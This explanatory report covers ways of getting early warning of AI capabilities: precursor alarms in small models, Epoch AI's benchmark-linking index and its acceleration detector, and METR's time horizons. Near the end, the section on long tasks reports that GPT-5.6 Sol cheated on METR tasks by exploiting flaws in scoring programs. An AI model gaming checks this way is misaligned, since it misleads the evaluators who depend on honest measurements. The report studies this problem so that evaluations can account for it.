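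This surprised him because he had predicted that previous-token heads would form in the first 10 and set off false alarms. They did not form because the current token in his artificial language was enough to predict the next one, so without repetition, information about the previous token was useless. The perfect record was therefore partly due to the language being easy.

Howe next designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so a previous-token head helps a model whether or not the model ever learns to copy. He did 10 blocked training runs in this language, and the alarm sounded in all of them.

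His solution was a combined rule that raises an alarm only when the previous-token head and early signs of copying in the model's behaviour appear at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the 10 trap-language runs or the 10 earlier runs without repetition. In 10 trap-language runs that did gain the ability, the alarms came in the same order as the ability's arrival, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural sign would not have worked alone. In the original language, its timing was almost unrelated to the ability's arrival (rank correlation −0.03), and in the trap language it briefly gave a false signal in two runs.

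Howe calls the false-alarm rates certified, which is too strong for samples this small. With no false alarms in 10 runs, the true rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Even for all 33 blocked runs in the preprint, the limit would be about 9%. The sample also covers only the kinds of blocked run that he thought to build, and the simple alarm also had a perfect record until he tried the trap language.

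### Signals that failed

Before turning to language models, Howe tested warning signals on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. He pre-registered later tests, recording the predictions and pass marks before collecting the data, and several promising signals failed.

The weight norm, the overall size of a network's parameters, forecast grokking well in ordinary runs, but its median warning time fell to zero when Howe altered the training so that the norm no longer tracked progress. A forecaster that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of warning, about 60% of the wait for grokking, but it failed under the same change because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms. Developers often change their training methods between models,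 so a monitor that works on one model may fail on the next without any visible sign.

The most impressive lead, 34,200 steps, came from a spectral signal, which is based on the eigenvalues of matrices inside the network and needs no labelled examples. In a pre-registered test, however, the signal gave false alarms on new blocked runs, and it turned out to detect mostly whether Howe had altered the training. In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because the blocked networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before their jump.

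These failures are a reason for caution about other signals that seem to give early warning. Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer proposed spectral warning signals in 2026 and tried them in four settings, but did not give lead times or false-alarm rates. He also cites 2023 work by Notsawo and colleagues, who used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network would grok, but not when.

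*Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a signal calculated from a small image model's internal activity, again without labels. After two epochs of normal training, the researchers switched one copy of the model to very small batches. Within 25 batches, the signal clearly distinguished this copy from a normally trained one, while the difference in training loss was still within the noise. But the altered copy later did better on one measure of quality, so the signal indicated a change without showing whether it was for the worse. The test also required a normal copy for comparison, which a developer training one large model would not have.

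### From small models to large ones

Among these studies, only Howe's tested dated forecasts against runs in which the ability could not form. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* also has a record of dated alarms, but its median lead time was zero. None of these signals has a forecasting record on the largest current models. Howe trained his models on a single consumer graphics card, and the public models he examined had at most about 1 billion parameters.

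Those public models support the order of events. In seven series from three model families, the previous-token head appeared before copying did. After 1 billion tokens, one OLMo-2 model had the head but could not copy. The next checkpoint Howe used was at 21 billion tokens, so copying could have emerged at almost any point in between, which leaves the lead time uncertain. Public releases also usually contain only one run per configuration, which makes it impossible to test forecasts of differences between runs. One small Pythia model partly lost its copying ability later in training, which a single event date does not capture.

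The result comes from a single-author preprint, and the author kept the pre-registration in his own public code repository, not with an independent registry. The spread in arrival times was 1.31, just above the minimum of 1.30 that he had set. The blind tests make the result more credible, and the experiments are cheap enough for others to repeat.

Even if the experiment were repeated successfully, developers would still face the harder problem of deciding what to watch. Researchers understood how induction heads work years before Howe used them, and he acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. He suggests that developers find a precursor for each capability, then build blocked runs by removing the training data that the capability needs. That data is easy to identify for copying, but for finding software flaws it could include much of the code and technical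 writing that makes a model useful. A second large run would also be very expensive. Small blocked models would cost less, but they might lack the ability simply because they are small, so an alarm that did not go off on them would be weak evidence about its false-alarm rate on a large model.

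## Combining benchmark scores into one scale

Outside observers can't see inside a developer's training runs, so they mostly depend on benchmark scores, which are often public and cover many abilities. But a single benchmark measures progress only within a narrow range of ability, between the point where every model scores near zero and the point where the test is saturated.

Mathematics tests show both problems. According to data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in March 2023, so that test could measure little further improvement. Two harder tests are OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition exam for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder still. OpenAI's models scored as follows on these two tests, with the last three models set to high reasoning effort.

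| Model | Release | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | no score given |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 6% | 0% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 47% | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91% | 27% |

On the competition problems, scores rose by five percentage points in 17 months and then by 41 points in one month. Less than a year later, the test was nearly saturated. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath also rose sharply in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier early in the year, and that its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

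*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the same effect for individual questions. In its formula, a question's power to separate the leading models is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, and z, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the question has leaked into training data or developers have optimised for it. Any fixed test therefore separates the leading models less well as they improve, and its replacement needs harder questions, which fewer experts can write. The formula is a theoretical argument and does not measure how fast this happens to any real test.

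### Linking the tests

One solution is to combine many tests of different difficulty. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Test 2 shows how the two models compare, which also makes it possible to compare tests 1 and 3, although no model has taken both. With enough overlaps of this kind, researchers can place every model and every test on a single scale. Ho and colleagues do this with one equation:

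score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

In this equation, C_m is the capability of AI model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is steeper when the benchmark's questions span a narrower range of difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

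Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for a calculation by hand. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150:

- The difference between capability and difficulty is 150 − 145.4 = 4.6.
- Multiplying by the slope gives 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966.
- The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^−0.966) = 1/1.381, or about 72%.

Nobody observes capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all three at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks.

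The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They didn't use release dates or training compute to estimate capabilities, so the steady rise they found over time comes from the scores and isn't built into the method.

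The equation fits fairly well where there is enough data, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. It treats a model's ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the method to new results as they arrive and publishes the outcome as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end carry little information. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. It also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original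 paper, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index and its code is public. Anthropic has an internal version that includes its own benchmarks. Values from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest ECI value has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

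These rates give a rough idea of how much notice a benchmark provides. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of only 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A forecaster who wants long notice should therefore prefer tests with a shallow slope, although each new model moves the score less on these tests, so small improvements are harder to distinguish from noise.

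Epoch AI fits all models together, so new results can change the values of old models, which makes the index's record harder to check. One of its tables gives o3 an ECI of about 144 and a later one gives 147.1, a difference of about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. A fair test of whether the index gave a warning on some past date must use the values published at that date, because later revisions contain information that nobody had then.

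The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, so a faster rise in the index might come partly from how the scale is built. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in theory, but accepts that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

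A check by Ho and colleagues gives the objection some support. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. The data therefore don't determine the shape of the curve, although the shape affects how large a given gain appears, especially near the ends. The objection weakens the ranking of models less than it weakens claims about the speed of progress, which an acceleration alarm depends on.

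### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, the index might start to rise faster. Ho and colleagues built a detector for such a change. It takes the models that were the most capable at release and fits a line with a single break to their index values over time, estimating the position of the break from the data. It then divides the slope after the break by the slope before it and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 2.

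Real accelerations are too rare to test a detector on, so the researchers simulated them. In a typical simulation, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Model capability rose at a realistic pace until it sped up in 2027, while benchmark difficulty rose steadily throughout. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise. The detector received only these scores.

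With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months of the change. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and an eightfold speed-up took about as long to detect as a doubling.

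The detector performed much worse in simulations with no acceleration, where it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The highest values in a noisy series are partly due to luck. Because the detector can put the break anywhere, it will often find a place where a few models that scored high by chance make the later slope look steeper.

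On the real data, the detector placed the break in April 2024. On the researchers' original scale, where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 units apart, the leading models improved by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The later pace was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of 2, so the detector raised no alarm. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. Epoch AI later reported a similar change on the ECI scale, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

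If the pace of progress really did nearly double, a rule that requires a full doubling narrowly missed the change. Lowering the threshold to 1.9 would have caught it, but a threshold chosen after seeing the result is not evidence that the rule works.

The detector placed the break in April, five months before reasoning models arrived in September, but it used scores from those models to find it, so the index did not give advance notice of them. The April date may also be too early, because a bent line can fit a sudden jump by getting steeper before it. Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models improved faster than the old trend.

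### What an alarm is worth

A detector with a 38% false-alarm rate can still be useful, but its alarms need careful interpretation. Suppose that the pace of progress doubles in 10% of the periods tested, and that the detector catches 90% of these accelerations. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 would then have an acceleration and 900 would not, and the detector would catch 90 of the 100 accelerations. The table shows how the value of an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate.

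| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 90 | 126 | 42% |
| 38% | 90 | 342 | 21% |
| 54% | 90 | 486 | 16% |

At the average rate, an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 10% to about 21%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the probability to about 2%, as only 10 of the 568 periods without an alarm contain an acceleration.

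The starting probability matters as much as the detector. Someone who has other reasons to put the chance of an acceleration at 30% would raise it to about 50% after an alarm. If a second detector had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first one's, alarms from both would raise the probability from 10% to about 38%.

Independent evidence of the acceleration is hard to find, however. METR's time-horizon data also show progress speeding up in 2024, by about 40% in October according to Epoch AI. The essay on y-axes suggests that one measurement artefact could explain both results, because people create and choose benchmarks in response to the models they have. A source that doesn't depend on test scores, such as OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, would be a better second check. But that record misses most gains from post-training, so its flatness in 2024 neither confirms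 nor refutes the acceleration.

Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector, alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They describe it as fairly ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that is checked repeatedly. A detector run every month has many chances to raise a false alarm, and sequential testing methods set the alarm threshold to account for this.

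### Scores that the index does not predict

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score predicted from its index value. A large positive residual means the model does better on that benchmark than its general ability would suggest, so residuals can point to a specific ability that the index averages away.

For example, in the settings Epoch AI tested, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 both had an ECI of about 138.6, so the formula predicts the same score for both on any test. On OTIS Mock AIME, o3-mini scored 64% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%, so the prediction was off by at least 12 percentage points for at least one of them. Ho and colleagues found similar patterns among developers. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, and lower than predicted on a test involving images, while Gemini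 models scored higher than predicted on the image test.

One large residual is weak evidence. Flagging the most extreme 5% of residuals would produce about two flags by chance for a model tested on 41 benchmarks. Unexpectedly high scores by the same model on several related benchmarks are more convincing, and Epoch AI now publishes indices for such groups. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on mathematics like a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these indices can reveal a sudden jump by one model but not which field is progressing fastest in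 the long run.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

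The two models had looked alike because some of the scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were close to saturation. The difference became visible after researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which require a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Outsiders could see the residual only when Epoch AI published its analysis in June, two months after the model's limited release. Anthropic could have made the same calculation before release, provided that suitable tests existed.

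The result also covers only part of what Anthropic claimed, because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark (one the best models have not nearly completed) for discovering flaws in source code. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Residuals cannot separate these explanations without an unsaturated benchmark for discovery.

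### Faulty questions

An index inherits the errors of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks have high error rates, and cite reviews of SWE-bench Verified and of OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. If an answer key is wrong or a task is impossible, even a perfect model is marked wrong, so the highest achievable score is below 100%.

Suppose that 10% of a test's questions are impossible and a model scores 88%. It has solved nearly 98% of the solvable questions, but the formula treats it as still well short of the top. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, and with no other scores to correct the error, this would underrate the model by about 8.5 points, or seven months of progress. Such errors do the most harm near saturation, where they can make rapid progress look like a plateau.

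When the share of impossible questions is known, scores can be rescaled to account for it. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the full attack that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score, and found that any maximum of at least 50% gave similar results. For CyberGym, a test on 1,507 past flaws, Epoch AI set the maximum at 95% because about one description in twenty was too vague, though it suspects this correction is too small. Rescaling works only after somebody has examined the questions, and it doesn't help with the opposite error, in which a faulty checker accepts a wrong solution.

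### Training for the test

Developers can also raise scores without improving the underlying ability, by training on the test questions or close imitations of them. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in benchmarks from 2024 onwards by comparing 9 on which at least one major developer had publicly reported results with 10 on which none had. Models seemed more capable on the first group by 0.12 units, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the researchers found no significant evidence of gaming.

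That is only mildly reassuring. With 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, and a developer may train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without reporting a score on it. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are optimised for benchmarks more aggressively than other models.

A constant amount of gaming would interfere less with detecting an acceleration than a change in that amount would. If every generation of models gained five points from training for tests, the whole curve would be five points too high, but its slope would stay the same. If developers began to train for tests much more intensively in one year, the index would rise faster and could set off a false alarm. Hidden questions and new tests are the best protection. Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent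 leaderboards. This reduces the risk that developers publish only their best scores, but it doesn't remove the gains from training for tests.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The people who run an index choose its benchmarks, and a different set could give a different trend. Ho and colleagues found that their trend does not depend on a handful of benchmarks. They removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and estimated the yearly rate of progress each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

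However, removing benchmarks at random cannot correct a bias that most of them share. The researchers think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random subset would usually lean the same way. The method also counts each benchmark as one unit, however many questions it has, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Estimating the difficulty of individual questions would solve that problem, but many benchmarks publish only an overall score.

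### Capabilities that the benchmarks leave out

For dangerous capabilities, missing tests are a bigger problem than biased ones. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to evaluate. A language model sorted the questions, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

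The study found zero coverage partly because of which tests the researchers chose. They excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, and almost 90% of the questions came from two of the six collections, MMLU and a test of social bias. Short questions with fixed answers are also unlikely to test self-replication. The study is good evidence that the best-known question sets provide no warning of these capabilities, but it does not show that nobody tests for them.

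Coverage of cyber capabilities has improved since then. Epoch AI's general index still contains almost no cyber benchmarks, but the company added 34 of them to build its cyber index. This index can also indicate how soon an ability will spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year after a cyber ability first appears in a closed model before it reaches a model that anyone can download and modify. The real gap may be longer if training for tests raises the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed models.

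Epoch AI's domain indices cover only mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so there is no comparable index for evading oversight or self-replication. Building one would require several tests of such abilities, with scores from many of the same models, before anyone could estimate a trend or notice a score that departs from it.

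## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

A capability index ranks models, but a score of 150 has no meaning outside the index's own scale. Time horizons use a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

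A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a person. It doesn't mean that the model can work for four hours without help, and the model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours. AISI uses human time the same way in its cyber tests.

### From task times to a horizon

METR needed tasks easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest. No single benchmark covered that range, so METR combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest and hardest sets. The easiest contains 66 single steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, contains machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third set, HCAST, covers much of the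 range between them.

METR then timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks. A task's length is the average time it took the people who completed it, or an estimate if nobody did. METR also ran each model on the tasks repeatedly and scored the attempts with a program.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person and H is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how much the predicted success rate falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two minutes count as much as the step from one hour to two hours.

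The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7, the calculation for 80% is:

- An 80% success rate requires β(log₂ H − log₂ t) to equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386.
- Dividing by the slope gives 1.386/0.7, or 1.98 doublings.
- The task must therefore be shorter than 4 hours by a factor of 2^1.98, or about 3.9, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour.

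| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's summary of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. The best models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people under 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about 4 hours. METR suggests that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, which fits the earlier arithmetic of ten-step answers.

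### The trend and its doubling time

The first four values in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, and the last two from later measurements.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
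| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, limited | at least 16 hours |

The individual values are less precise than they look. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure from the previous version of the test. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to only four to six weeks of progress at recent rates of improvement.

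The choice of doubling time has a larger effect on forecasts. The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January table gives three rates, each fitted to a different set of models. The last column shows how long a 12-hour horizon would take to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, at each rate.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 hours to 160 hours |
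|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

The fit to models since 2024 describes the current pace best if progress has sped up, but it covers the shortest period. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic are about four months, close to the middle row. A developer who wants enough time to prepare would do better to plan for the fastest of these rates, because if progress turns out to be slower, the main consequence is that some testing was done too early.

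Even people who work closely with the data have made forecasts that were too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits forecasts for all of 2026 that its author, who has since joined METR, made on 14 January. Within weeks, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails, and these became scarce in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that version 1.1 of the test needed longer tasks, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so Claude Mythos Preview has a lower bound instead of an estimate.

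Five tasks can establish little about a model's horizon. If a model with a slope of 0.7 completes three of five 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 24 hours. If it completes four, the horizon is 63 hours, and if it completes all five, these tasks set no upper limit. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, but they add little information once a model completes nearly all of them.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart.

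Cheating made the next measurements less reliable. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. The estimate is higher if those attempts count as successes rather than failures. METR did not consider the figures robust.

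The lowest and highest estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. An alarm set at 40 hours, one working week, would not have gone off under the strictest count but would have under the other two. The developer therefore has to decide how to count cheating when defining the alarm, before the test. The lowest estimate is the safest basis for saying what the model demonstrably did. But it could be too low to use as a warning, because a model that found a shortcut on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly.

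### Unrealistic tasks, few people and a 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, partly because the tasks are unlike real work. METR's paper lists five systematic differences, and Witkin credits its authors with being open about them. For instance, a program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. No task requires the model to cooperate or compete with other agents, few require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few punish a single mistake heavily.

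Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, and his colleagues have a related worry about benchmarks in general. Developers can train models on tasks that are precise enough to score automatically, so models may improve faster on those tasks than in ordinary work.

METR doesn't dispute that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* to correct misinterpretations of the research, and METR has since added more open-ended tasks. If the tasks models could complete in real work were always a quarter as long, the measured horizon would be two doublings too high, but its doubling time would be right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company logs that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is widening, which would make the doubling time wrong too.

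Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. If these people are unusually fast or slow, every task length and every horizon is wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters by repeating METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. METR had treated each time as exactly known and left out people who tried and failed.

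The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes little because multiplying all task lengths by the same number shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope.

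This answers much of Witkin's objection if the question is how fast AI is progressing, but less of it if the question is when a model will reach a given horizon. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by almost five months in either direction. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that the available data cannot rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than the records show, and the true trend would be steeper.

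Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% success bar. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter, and Witkin acknowledges that these have improved at a similar rate. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as the slope stays the same, so both double at the same pace.

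Many jobs, however, require far more than 80% reliability. The model in the earlier example, with its 50% horizon of 4 hours, would have a 95% horizon of 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. Horizons at these higher levels are also harder to measure, because a few faulty tasks can prevent any model from reaching 99%.

Whether a 50% success threshold is too lenient depends on the use. It is too lenient for tasks where each failure is damaging and hard to notice. But someone looking for a flaw in a program may be able to try many times and keep only the attempt that works. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Even a warning set at 50% could come too late for that kind of misuse.

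### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a wider set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development, and concluded that these abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

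METR estimated how long the new long tasks would take people, because timing people on them would be very expensive. Three people each working on a 100-hour task at $150 an hour would cost $45,000, and some of them might not finish. The estimates allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but they also make the results depend more on its judgement of difficulty.

For one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can pass the bar without being useful in practice. The change in rating is more interesting for early warning, since it suggests improvement before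 the models can do the job well. Still, it is a single step on a coarse scale that depends on human opinion.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, when its staff had ten business days of access to the model and used five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). One task used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Another was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

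The gap between coding and judgement probably comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check the result at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. If this is right, a time horizon built mostly from checkable tasks gives early notice of gains in coding and mathematics but may overstate how close models are to doing research alone. Matt Putz, a researcher on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

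### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon also leaves out cost. Two models may complete the same task, one for $5 and the other for $5,000. METR's expenditure horizon compares how much a person and an AI must spend to achieve the same improvement. The comparison converts human labour, the computing power for experiments and the cost of running the AI into dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

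AI agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then stall, while people continue to make progress as they spend more. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same gain. In the table's invented example, a person needs $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

| Budget | Improvement by the AI | Improvement by a person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
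| $10,000 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The AI's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With less money than that, the AI is the better investment, and with more, the person is.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, whose public record lets researchers estimate how much work the human progress took. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

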